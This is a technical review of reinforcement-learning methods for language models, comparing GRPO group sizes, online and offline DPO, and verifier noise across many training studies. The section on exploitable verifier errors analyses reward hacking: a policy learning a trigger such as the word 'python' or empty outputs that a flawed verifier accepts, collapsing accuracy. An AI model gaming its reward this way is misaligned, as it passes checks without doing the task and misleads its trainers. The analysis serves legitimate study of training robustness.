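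Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a bonus that kept varying. Agents performed household tasks in a text-based game and earned the bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, differences in reward came almost entirely from the predictions. With division by the standard deviation, the agents ended up predicting perfectly, but success fell to zero in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Reducing the weight to 0.01 did not help. Without the division, success reached 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO with no bonus.

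These runs support the explanation, but the danger is probably smaller for whole answers than the runs suggest. Wang's software normalised rewards over all the steps in a group, which allowed advantages of 5 to 9. With one reward per rollout, advantages in a group of four can't exceed about 1.7. Wang didn't try groups of two.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the loss of information with two rollouts and two binary rewards, where total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2. They propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. For a pair with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format, this gives the two-sample RLOO advantages before a final rescaling over the batch. Two wrong answers that differ only in format would get ±0.1 before that rescaling.

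Amplifying a bonus can also be useful. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues with four rollouts, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, the figure was 0%, while average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. They attribute the failure to unstable training, but a format reward that was too weak without amplification could also explain it. On mathematics problems with 16 rollouts, reducing the weight of a bonus for short responses from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran too long. Giving the bonus only for correct answers had a much larger effect. Overlong responses on AIME, a competition benchmark, rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. With two rollouts, this rule would make two wrong answers tie again.

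*Prism-GRPO* (2026) deliberately uses a graded quality score to learn from groups of robot trials that all succeed or all fail. With 512 rollouts per update, the score helped most in groups of eight and hardly at all in groups of 32, which rarely have only one outcome. Pairs have only one outcome more often than groups of eight, so such a score could help them even more, provided that it measures something the trainer wants.

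A bonus for differing from the other answer also cancels in a pair, because both answers receive it and GRPO subtracts the mean. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used pairs to train a model to reproduce the spread of human opinions on survey questions, and penalised it for giving the same answer twice. With GRPO, the model settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A version that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward cut the error to 0.08.

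### Mistaken verdicts

Now suppose rewards are right or wrong again, but the verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $n$ of right ones. The measured pass rate is

$$\tilde p=(1-n)\,p+f(1-p)=f+(1-f-n)\,p .$$

The trainer sees only the verdicts, so the expected 2-GRPO update is $\nabla\tilde p$. If $f$ and $n$ depend only on whether an answer is truly correct, they stay constant as the policy changes, and

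$$\nabla\tilde p=(1-f-n)\,\nabla p .$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used error rates of $f=0.1$ and $n=0.2$ in its experiments, which give a factor of 0.7. With these rates, the verifier labels a pair of one right and one wrong answer correctly 72% of the time, swaps the labels 2% of the time and otherwise gives both the same label. The factor is the difference between 72% and 2%. The verifier also sometimes gives different labels to two wrong answers or two right ones. At a pass rate of 0.25, such pairs make up 30% of those that produce an update. Their updates add noise but cancel out on average.

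*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.90. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a factor of 0.50. If $f+n$ exceeds 1, the factor is negative and training lowers the true pass rate.

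For pairs, the factor is exact even when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because every pair with two different verdicts has the same standard deviation. In larger groups, verdict errors also change the prompt's weight. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 reduce the expected update to 70% of its error-free value for 2-GRPO and to just over half for 16-GRPO. The accepted wrong answers make the prompt look easier, so 16-GRPO gives it less extra weight.

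Experiments with larger groups suggest that random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a model to write code with eight rollouts per prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that a factor of 0.3 lowered its score from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections, and to 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped all the verdicts in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups flipped, results stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, though the uncertainty was larger than one point. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of verdicts independently in the same study lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. For pairs, both kinds of flip at a rate of 10% shrink the average update by the same factor, 0.8. But independent flips also give different verdicts to rollouts that deserve the same one, creating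 updates in groups that should produce none, which may explain the greater damage.

Some errors depend on the prompt instead. If the stored solution to the fractions problem were 4/3, GRPO with any group size would teach the model to answer 4/3. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct solutions with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the solutions were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

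### Errors the policy can exploit

The factor $1-f-n$ no longer describes the whole update if the policy can change its own error rates, for instance by learning a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The expected 2-GRPO update is then

$$\nabla\tilde p=(1-f-n)\,\nabla p+(1-p)\,\nabla f-p\,\nabla n .$$

The middle term pushes the policy towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and it matters most on hard prompts, where $1-p$ is close to 1. The last term pushes the policy away from correct answers that the verifier rejects, which is often harmless.

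Suppose the verifier accepts empty answers, and the policy rarely produces one on a prompt where all its other answers fail. One empty answer among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, compared with 1 in a pair. The group of 16 is also about eight times as likely to contain one, but GRPO divides the sum of the group's contributions by 16 instead of 2, which cancels the difference in frequency. So for the same total number of rollouts, the larger group pushes the policy towards the empty answer about 3.9 times as hard on average.

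Part of this comes from a larger overall step, because 16-GRPO also gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 a weight of 1.93 instead of 1. Relative to such prompts, a rare exploit counts about twice as much in groups of 16 as in pairs. The same is true of a rare correct answer, so a trainer who switches to pairs to slow down exploits also slows down learning from the first solutions to hard problems. With RLOO, group size doesn't change the average update.

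Online DPO with a fixed reference has another partial defence, because its fading weight slows the exploit, though it never reverses it.

Exploits can ruin a training run. In one controlled study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The arithmetic of pairs may explain this. An answer's expected advantage is its chance of acceptance minus the measured pass rate, so a trigger that works half the time has a negative expected advantage once the policy already passes more than half the time. In another study, with a language model as judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

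No experiment with a noisy or exploitable verifier seems to have trained on groups of two, and Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between group size and errors correlated within a group as unexplored. The advantage of pairs against rare exploits is therefore still a prediction from the formulas.

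## Training runs that compare two rollouts with larger groups

Wu and colleagues trained the same models with pairs and with groups of 16, and the pairs did almost as well with an eighth of the rollouts. Other experiments have favoured larger groups, some with the best results at 32 or 64 rollouts per group. Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held fixed as group size changed. A larger group uses more rollouts in total if the number of updates and the number of prompts per update stay the same, but leaves room for fewer prompts if the total number of rollouts is fixed.

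### Pairs against groups of 16

Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They trained the Qwen2.5-Math models on either MATH, a set of competition problems, or 7,500 problems drawn at random from the DAPO training set to match the size of MATH. They trained the distilled model only on MATH. Every run made ten passes over its data, which came to about 150,000 rollouts for 2-GRPO and 1.2 million for 16-GRPO.

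They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, where it generated 32 answers per problem. They report the average accuracy of those answers and *pass@32*, the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 was right. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, with 2-GRPO first in each pair of numbers.

| Model and training data | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Pass@32 after (%) | Training hours |
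|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 55.6 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 / 39.9 | 57.8 / 56.2 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 / 43.8 | 61.7 / 63.6 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 / 35.9 | 55.1 / 55.6 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 / 42.9 | 59.7 / 57.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO achieved 98.1% of the performance of 16-GRPO with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% covers both accuracy and pass@32; averaged over all the runs, 2-GRPO kept 97.4% of 16-GRPO's accuracy and 99.9% of its pass@32. Both figures include what the models could do before training. 16-GRPO raised average accuracy by 17.0 points and 2-GRPO by 15.9, so 2-GRPO achieved 94% of the improvement. For the distilled model, which started with the highest accuracy, it achieved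 85%.

The results for single benchmarks vary much more. 16-GRPO had the higher accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the smaller models. 2-GRPO did better in the other six, all with the 7B model. Its largest lead was 2.8 points on AMC 2023, a school competition, after training on MATH. But after training on the DAPO subset, the 7B model scored 4.9 points lower with 2-GRPO than with 16-GRPO on the same benchmark, the largest loss in the table. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

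On pass@32, 2-GRPO scored higher than 16-GRPO in 14 of the 25 comparisons. The 7B model gained 5.4 points on OlympiadBench in one run and 4.6 points on AIME 2025 in the other. The worst result for 2-GRPO was also on AIME 2025, where the distilled model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once, compared with 56.4% after 16-GRPO, a difference of about three of the 30 problems. That gap may partly reflect how well each version had learned to finish within the shorter limit used in the tests, since the distilled model could write up to 8,192 tokens in training but only 4,096 in the tests.

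(Three of the differences printed in the paper's table don't match the scores beside them. For example, it gives the 1.5B Qwen model's loss of accuracy on AIME after DAPO training as 2.50 points, but the scores differ by 1.45.)

### Resampling, vision and code

Pairs tie more often once a model solves most of its training problems, so Wu and colleagues also tried a version of 2-GRPO that resamples after a tie. In a longer run on MATH, this version reached a higher test score than 16-GRPO in less time. However, they didn't use resampling with 16-GRPO. It might also have improved, since a group of 16 gives no gradient when all its rollouts get the same reward.

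They also trained a 7B model on geometry problems with diagrams and another on programming problems. For both, they plot test results against training time and conclude that 2-GRPO also works well outside mathematics. They give no final scores for these runs, so it is hard to say how close the two methods were.

### What else differed between the two methods

Both methods averaged each update over 512 rollouts, drawn from 256 prompts in 2-GRPO and 32 in 16-GRPO. Assuming each rollout was used in only one update, ten passes over 7,500 problems gave about 290 updates for 2-GRPO and about 2,340 for 16-GRPO. To compensate, Wu and colleagues gave 2-GRPO a learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-6}$.

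The most useful missing comparison is 16-GRPO with only 150,000 rollouts. It would use each problem 1.25 times on average and make the same 290 updates as 2-GRPO. At the original learning rate it would probably learn too little, so a fair test would raise that rate as well. The experiment shows that these models can get most of the improvement from far fewer than 1.2 million rollouts, but without this comparison it doesn't show that pairs work better than larger groups when rollouts are limited.

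A further experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained on MATH with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, again with the same number of passes, but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the expected update is the same for every group size up to a constant, so this experiment tests the effect of noise more cleanly than the main runs. They describe similar progress at every size, and higher training rewards for runs with more rollouts in total. The gap between training and test scores was slightly wider for groups of 4 and 8 than for pairs. They suggest that pairs may have a stabilising effect, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

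The eightfold learning rate is harder to judge. It follows a rule that Goyal and colleagues published in 2017 for training image classifiers, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, where a step is proportional to the gradient. With Adam, step length depends mostly on the learning rate. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AdamW, a common variant. At eight times the learning rate, 290 steps can therefore move the parameters about as far as 2,340 steps at the original rate, so the small number of updates did not necessarily put 2-GRPO at a disadvantage.

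Whether eight is the right factor depends on where the noise in the gradient comes from. If noise dominates the gradient and comes mostly from the choice of prompts, using eight times as many prompts would reduce the noise's typical size by a factor of $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8. Adam would scale the smaller gradient back up, so more of each step would go in the right direction, and a learning rate 2.8 times as high would be enough to match eight steps with the smaller batch.

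If the noise comes mostly from the rollouts, it hardly shrinks, because both methods use 512 rollouts per update. The factor of eight then gives the right expected progress, but the random part of the movement is about 2.8 times as large as it would be over eight smaller steps. So the rule doesn't make the two methods equivalent in either case. Only a search over learning rates for each method could show which one the rule favoured.

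Wu and colleagues also report no repeated training runs. Sampling 32 answers to each problem makes the tests more precise, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated with a different random seed, which matters when the average difference is only one point.

Finally, the experiment didn't train any model with DPO, so it can't test the claim in the paper's title that GRPO is secretly DPO. The results support the practical claim that two rollouts are enough, but they are equally good evidence for two-sample RLOO, which assigns the same advantages.

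### The same rollouts in larger or smaller groups

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used 1,024 rollouts in every update but varied how they divided them among prompts, from 256 prompts with four rollouts each to eight prompts with 128 each.

They ran every setting five times and tested the models at five points between 200 and 800 updates. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every point but the first, and groups of 16 were close behind at 300 and 800 updates. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

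On MATH they trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one run per setting. The table shows its final test accuracy in per cent.

| Rollouts per update | Groups of 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | **78.2** | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | **78.2** | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | **77.6** |

Groups of 64 came first in two of the three rows, but they were never more than 1.4 points ahead of groups of four. Scores in the first row also rise and fall without a clear pattern as groups grow. Groups of four beat groups of eight by 1.9 points, and groups of 16 beat groups of 32 by 1.3. Chance alone could therefore explain the larger groups' lead.

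All 18 runs finished between 74.9% and 78.2%. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, and their two group sizes finished within 0.7 points of each other on MATH-500. If this model reaches about the same accuracy however the trainer divides up the rollouts, 16-GRPO might also have done well with an eighth as many rollouts, which their experiment didn't test.

But the table doesn't show how pairs would perform, because its smallest groups had four rollouts and the step from four to two adds the most noise. Under the same assumptions that gave 7% more variance for groups of 16, the group baseline adds about a third to the rollout noise in groups of four and doubles it in pairs. Going from four rollouts to two therefore adds about twice as much noise as going from 128 to four. For the same total number of rollouts, though, pairs would cover twice as many prompts as groups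 of four.

### How noise changes the direction of the update

Since Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient, what matters most is its direction. Wei and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between the gradient of a batch and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a batch of $N$ rollouts, they find that its average is close to

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}} .$$

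Here $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, and it equals 1 for an unbiased method. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance per rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. In the harder task, making a two-legged robot run, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of five actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. At 4,032, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 for 4,096 rollouts and 0.34 for 512. If pairs doubled the noise scale, these would fall to 0.58 and 0.24. Using pairs would then reduce the accuracy of the gradient's direction as much as halving the number of rollouts.

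Wei and colleagues report that for batches of 4,096 rollouts, groups of 16 were at or near the best size by this measure. This somewhat supports using larger groups when the number of rollouts is fixed. But the tasks used graded rewards rather than right-or-wrong ones, and Wei and colleagues did not measure this on language models.

Their training runs on mathematics include pairs, but not as a test of group size. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 800 updates with three seeds and compared GRPO with PPO, which has a critic. GRPO used two groups of two for a batch of four rollouts, four groups of four for a batch of 16, and groups of 16 for batches of 256 or more.

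In the two smallest batches, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO. With 1,024 or more rollouts, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. So a critic helped only when there were few rollouts. This goes against Wu and colleagues' view that the baseline's accuracy doesn't matter, but it fits their results, since they used 512 rollouts per update.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, however, because the critic was trained beforehand and had access to the reference solution. It also assigned different credit to different tokens, which GRPO can't do. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline did about as well as one that also helped assign credit, which suggests that the baseline accounts for much of the benefit there.

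### More rollouts for the same number of updates

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found that pairs did clearly worse than larger groups in training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a number game in which the player reaches a target by arithmetic. Groups of four gave higher accuracy than pairs, while groups of eight added little more. With pairs, the training objective also fluctuated more, and the model moved further from its starting point.

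Lian notes that each training step takes more computation with larger groups, so the number of prompts per update apparently stayed the same. If so, pairs had half as many rollouts per update as groups of four and a quarter as many as groups of eight. Lian's comparison therefore shows what happens when a trainer reduces only the group size, whereas Wu and colleagues added prompts to make up for the smaller groups.

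Lian attributes the fluctuations to computing the mean and standard deviation from only two rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation can't be the cause, because it is the same in every pair with one right and one wrong answer. But Lian's reward also included points for format, which carry more weight in pairs than in larger groups and may have added to the fluctuations.

Groups of two rollouts did badly with DAPO when there was no KL penalty. The model drifted far from its starting point and its answers became noticeably shorter. Lian recommends a stronger penalty for small groups in GRPO to keep training stable, but found that too strong a penalty also lowered accuracy.

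Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with fixed group sizes from 2 to 128. Each run had 300 updates with a batch size of four and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. From groups of eight upwards, accuracy rose slowly with group size:

| Group size | 8 | 10 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
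| Accuracy (%) | 52.8 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 |

Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Going from 32 rollouts to 128 increased compute from 11.7 to 44.5 GPU-hours but raised accuracy by only half a point.

In a more convincing comparison, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and repeated each setting with three seeds. Groups of 32 reached 88.5% (±0.3 points), and groups of eight reached 86.1% (±0.4). This is the clearest difference between group sizes in any of these experiments, but here too the larger groups had four times as many rollouts.

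Fayyazi and colleagues' method starts with two rollouts per prompt and adds more, up to 32, until the answers agree closely enough. In the same setting, it reached 88.9%, about as good as groups of 32, and by the end of training it used only 5.8 rollouts per prompt on average. This suggests that most prompts don't need 32 rollouts. However, the method also scales the advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, so the choice of group size may not fully explain the result.

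### How far the designs explain the disagreement

The table below sorts the training comparisons by what they held constant. The fourth column shows the total number of rollouts used with the largest groups divided by the total used with the smallest.

| Experiment | Group sizes | Held fixed | Ratio of rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main runs | 2, 16 | Passes over the data, rollouts per update | 8 | 16 ahead by 1.0 point on average |
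| Wu and colleagues, no division | 2 to 16 | Passes over the data | 8 | Similar progress |
| Wu and colleagues, resampling for pairs | 2, 16 | Nothing, compared by time | Varies | Pairs ahead |
| Zhou and colleagues, GSM8K | 4 to 128 | Updates, rollouts per update | 1 | Best at 32, mostly not significant |
| Zhou and colleagues, MATH | 4 to 128 | Updates, rollouts per update | 1 | Best at 64 or 128, single runs |
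| Lian | 2 to 8 | Updates, apparently prompts per update | 4 | 4 ahead of 2, 8 little better than 4 |
| Fayyazi and colleagues, LoRA | 8 to 128 | Updates, prompts per update | 16 | 128 ahead of 8 by 2.5 points, within noise |
| Fayyazi and colleagues, full training | 8, 32 | Updates, prompts per update | 4 | 32 ahead by 2.4 points |

Differences in the total number of rollouts account for most of the disagreement. In nearly every comparison that larger groups clearly won, they also used more rollouts in total. When the totals were equal, the differences were about as large as expected from chance.

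Batch size probably explains why extra rollouts helped more in Fayyazi and colleagues' experiments than in Wu and colleagues'. Fayyazi and colleagues used four prompts per update, so even groups of eight gave only 32 rollouts. At that size the update is mostly noise, and every additional rollout helps. Wu and colleagues used 512 rollouts per update, which already gives a better update direction and leaves less to gain. Wei and colleagues saw the same levelling off in mathematics, where GRPO did no better with 4,096 rollouts per update than with 1,024.

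The designs don't explain why groups of 32 and 64 did slightly better with the same total number of rollouts. The difference may be due to chance or to the poorer baseline in small groups. Standard GRPO also gives hard and easy prompts more weight in larger groups, so these runs may differ in their objective as well as in their noise.

None of these experiments compares groups of two and 16 with the same total number of rollouts and a learning rate tuned separately for each. To equalize the rollouts on the data that Wu and colleagues used, groups of 16 would have to stop after 1.25 passes, or pairs would have to continue for 80. For the Qwen models on MATH, the evidence suggests that the two group sizes would perform similarly. The result for the distilled model is harder to predict, because that model lost the most from having fewer rollouts and no other experiment has varied its group size.

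## Training runs that compare online DPO with GRPO

The experiments on group size never trained a model with DPO, so they can't show whether GRPO improves on DPO trained with fresh pairs of right and wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared online DPO and GRPO directly on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The two methods finished within one point of each other on all three tests, and both scored higher than offline DPO. GRPO won by a wide margin in several other comparisons, but each of those changed more than the loss.

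### Old pairs, fresh pairs and groups of eight

Every run in the Meta experiment started from the company's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues left out proofs, which a program can't check by comparing final answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. They also removed synthetic problems because their answers might be wrong. That left about 257,000 problems.

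The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem, with the reported standard errors in brackets. As before, $s$ is the number of training steps between refreshes of the generating model.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
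| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

The four DPO runs differ in how fresh their pairs are. The last two rows, online DPO and GRPO, both use fresh rollouts and differ in the loss. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by 6.3 points on Math500 and 2.5 on the NuminaMath test set, while online DPO improved on it by 11.3 and 5.7 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 to 0.8 points on the three tests, with DPO ahead on Math500 and NuminaMath and GRPO ahead on AMC23.

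The pairs didn't need to come from the latest model. With 64 problems per step, one pass over the data takes about 4,000 steps, so the run with $s=100$ replaced its generating model only about 40 times per pass, yet it matched online DPO. Replacing the model this rarely lets a trainer generate the responses for 100 steps in parallel, without waiting for each update.

The reported standard errors seem too large for averages over 50 attempts. If they are right, all the differences among the last four rows could be noise, and on AMC23 even offline DPO can't be distinguished from the others. AMC23 has 40 problems, and at an accuracy of about one third, the error from sampling answers can't exceed about one point after 50 attempts. The reported errors are about five points, which is closer to what a single attempt at each problem would give. The averages are probably more precise than the table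 suggests. But none of these figures measures how much a score would change if training were repeated, and Lanchantin and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### How similar the two recipes were

Online DPO and GRPO used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and limit of 2,048 tokens per response. GRPO used eight rollouts per problem, the best of the three group sizes that Lanchantin and colleagues tried. On Math500, it scored 55.7 with four rollouts and 57.6 with 12. Their formula for the advantage subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also left out the averaging over length, which had made training less stable. Apart from a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), their GRPO was therefore RLOO multiplied by a constant.

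The online DPO run also used a policy-gradient method. It refreshed the reference model at every step, which kept DPO's logistic weight at one half and made the update on each pair equal to the 2-GRPO update times β (0.1 here). The near tie therefore doesn't show that the logistic weight is harmless when it varies.

The semi-online runs test the logistic weight better because, with $s=100$, the reference could be up to 99 steps old, which gave the margins time to grow. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the weight seems to have mattered little over 100 steps. It could still matter over a whole run with a fixed reference.

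The last two rows compare two ways of using the responses to a problem. GRPO trained on all eight, while DPO trained on one right and one wrong response. The result supports the pairwise reading of GRPO, because training on one pair per problem matched training on the whole group. But it doesn't show that *sampling* two responses is enough. Online DPO picked its pair from a larger pool, whose size Lanchantin and colleagues don't give, and a larger pool is more likely to contain both a right and a wrong response. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.25, two rollouts include both 37.5% of the time, and eight rollouts do so 90% of the time.

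Picking a pair from a pool also changes how much weight each problem gets. If the pool had eight responses, DPO would have given a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 about 1.6 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. GRPO without the division gave both the same weight. This difference had no obvious effect on accuracy either.

DPO and GRPO may have taken steps of different sizes despite their equal learning rates. Lanchantin and colleagues raised Adam's epsilon to $10^{-4}$ and clipped the gradient norm to 1. If they clipped the norm of the whole gradient, as is usual, a typical entry for one of the eight billion parameters was at most about $10^{-5}$. Epsilon then dominates Adam's denominator, and Adam no longer compensates for the small β in the DPO gradient. DPO may therefore have taken shorter steps than GRPO, unless both gradients were large enough to be clipped to the same norm.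 This difference in step size could easily produce a gap of less than a point.

The two methods also changed the model in a similar way. In every run on mathematics except offline DPO, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply, meaning the model concentrated its probability on fewer continuations. Offline DPO may have had the same effect, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the starting model. They added a reward for entropy to DPO, but couldn't find a setting that kept entropy stable throughout training.

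### Short answers and a fixed reference

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in online DPO, responses to mathematics problems became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in training, the model's short responses were correct more often than its long ones, so the contrast pairs taught it to be brief as well as correct. In the failed run, the model mainly learned to be brief. When they updated the reference model regularly, responses slowly grew longer.

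Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the cause was the distribution of response lengths, which peaked at both very short and very long responses. This explains why the model could drift towards short answers, but not why a fixed reference made the drift worse. DPO's logistic weight should have resisted the drift. Once the policy favours short responses more than the reference does, the weight decreases for pairs with a short right answer and a long wrong one, because their margin is positive, and increases for pairs with the lengths reversed, because their margin is negative.

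Noise is a more likely explanation for the collapse. With a fixed reference, long responses can have large margins in either direction, so some pairs lose almost all their weight while others get up to twice the weight they would have with a fresh reference. A few pairs can then dominate an update. Lanchantin and colleagues found that faster training made the collapse more likely, which fits this explanation. The GRPO run also kept its reference fixed, but used it only for the weak KL penalty.

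Online DPO scored about five points higher than offline DPO on Math500, but fresh pairs may not account for the whole gain. The semi-online and online runs also refreshed the reference model, which stayed fixed in the offline run.

### A learned reward for comparison

In a second set of runs, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how fresh the pairs were but kept the reference fixed in every DPO run. They trained the same model to follow ordinary user requests. A learned reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of another model, the length-corrected win rate was 53.2% for offline DPO and 83.1% for online DPO. Fresh responses can therefore make a large difference even when the reference stays fixed.

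GRPO scored 75.2% on the same benchmark, 7.9 points below online DPO, with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge. Online DPO also led on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, with that judge, but GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was the judge. So the two losses differed more here than on mathematics, possibly because GRPO without the division uses the size of the difference between rewards, while DPO uses only which reward is higher. The DPO runs also had a fixed reference, so their logistic weights could change. Responses grew longer this time, probably because the reward model gave long ones higher scores.

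### One pair or every pair

DPO can also use every response in the pool. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with GroupDPO, which pairs each right answer with each wrong one and averages the DPO loss over all the pairs. On mathematics it did no better than DPO on a single random pair. Adding a small amount of the GRPO loss also made no difference. With a fresh reference, the two losses push in the same direction, so adding one to the other mainly changes the size of the step. An extra term that directly raised the probability of right answers did not help either.

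*GroupDPO* (2026), a later paper that uses the same name for its method, came to a different conclusion. It compared four losses that use the whole group of responses with DPO on single pairs. For the open model Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 51.1–52.6% with the group losses and 46.5% with single pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 57.7–59.8% and 52.8%. The gains on Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, were at most 0.9 points.

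*GroupDPO* argues that averaging over all pairs keeps the expected gradient the same and reduces the noise from picking a pair at random. RLOO on a whole group has the same benefit over 2-GRPO. Meta's null result may mean that its runs had less noise to remove, or that other parts of the recipe limited accuracy. Both experiments compare only versions of DPO, so even the larger gains are evidence for using more responses, not for GRPO's way of turning rewards into advantages.

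### Another pairwise loss that kept pace

REBEL, a pairwise method other than DPO, also supports a near tie on mathematics. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025) describes it as a regression on the difference in reward between two sampled outputs. The trainer adjusts the policy until the log-ratio gap between two responses is proportional to the gap in their rewards. At the first step from a fresh reference, this gives an update along $s_+-s_-$ for a contrast pair and no update for a pair with equal rewards, which matches 2-GRPO up to a constant. Later steps differ because REBEL sets a target for each log-ratio gap, so its updates stop when the policy reaches the target and reverse if the policy overshoots it.

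*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) compared REBEL with GRPO, PPO and a new method on two sets of mathematics problems, using three models. Training reward rose at a similar rate per step with all four methods. REBEL's pairwise loss was therefore no slower than GRPO's group-based loss at raising training reward, though training reward doesn't measure test accuracy.

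### When offline pairs did as well as GRPO

*Aletheia* (2026) trained language models to judge code and found that offline DPO rivalled fully online GRPO at the larger model sizes. Each method used a batch size of 64 and ran for 781 steps. The DPO pairs were built from 100 responses per prompt, sampled from models of the same family as those being trained, so the wrong answers were probably close to mistakes the trained models would make themselves. But 100 responses also give far more to choose from than an ordinary GRPO group, so the comparison didn't match the amount of sampling.

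Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token, with DPO and GRPO, using four images per prompt for both. DPO was offline and used the best and worst of four images generated by the model before training. Across five reward models, it beat GRPO by 2.0 to 7.8 points on the kind of prompt used in training. GRPO did better by 0.6 to 1.9 points on GenEval, a benchmark with short, simple prompts. With two of the four reward models tested on GenEval, DPO scored below the original Janus-Pro.

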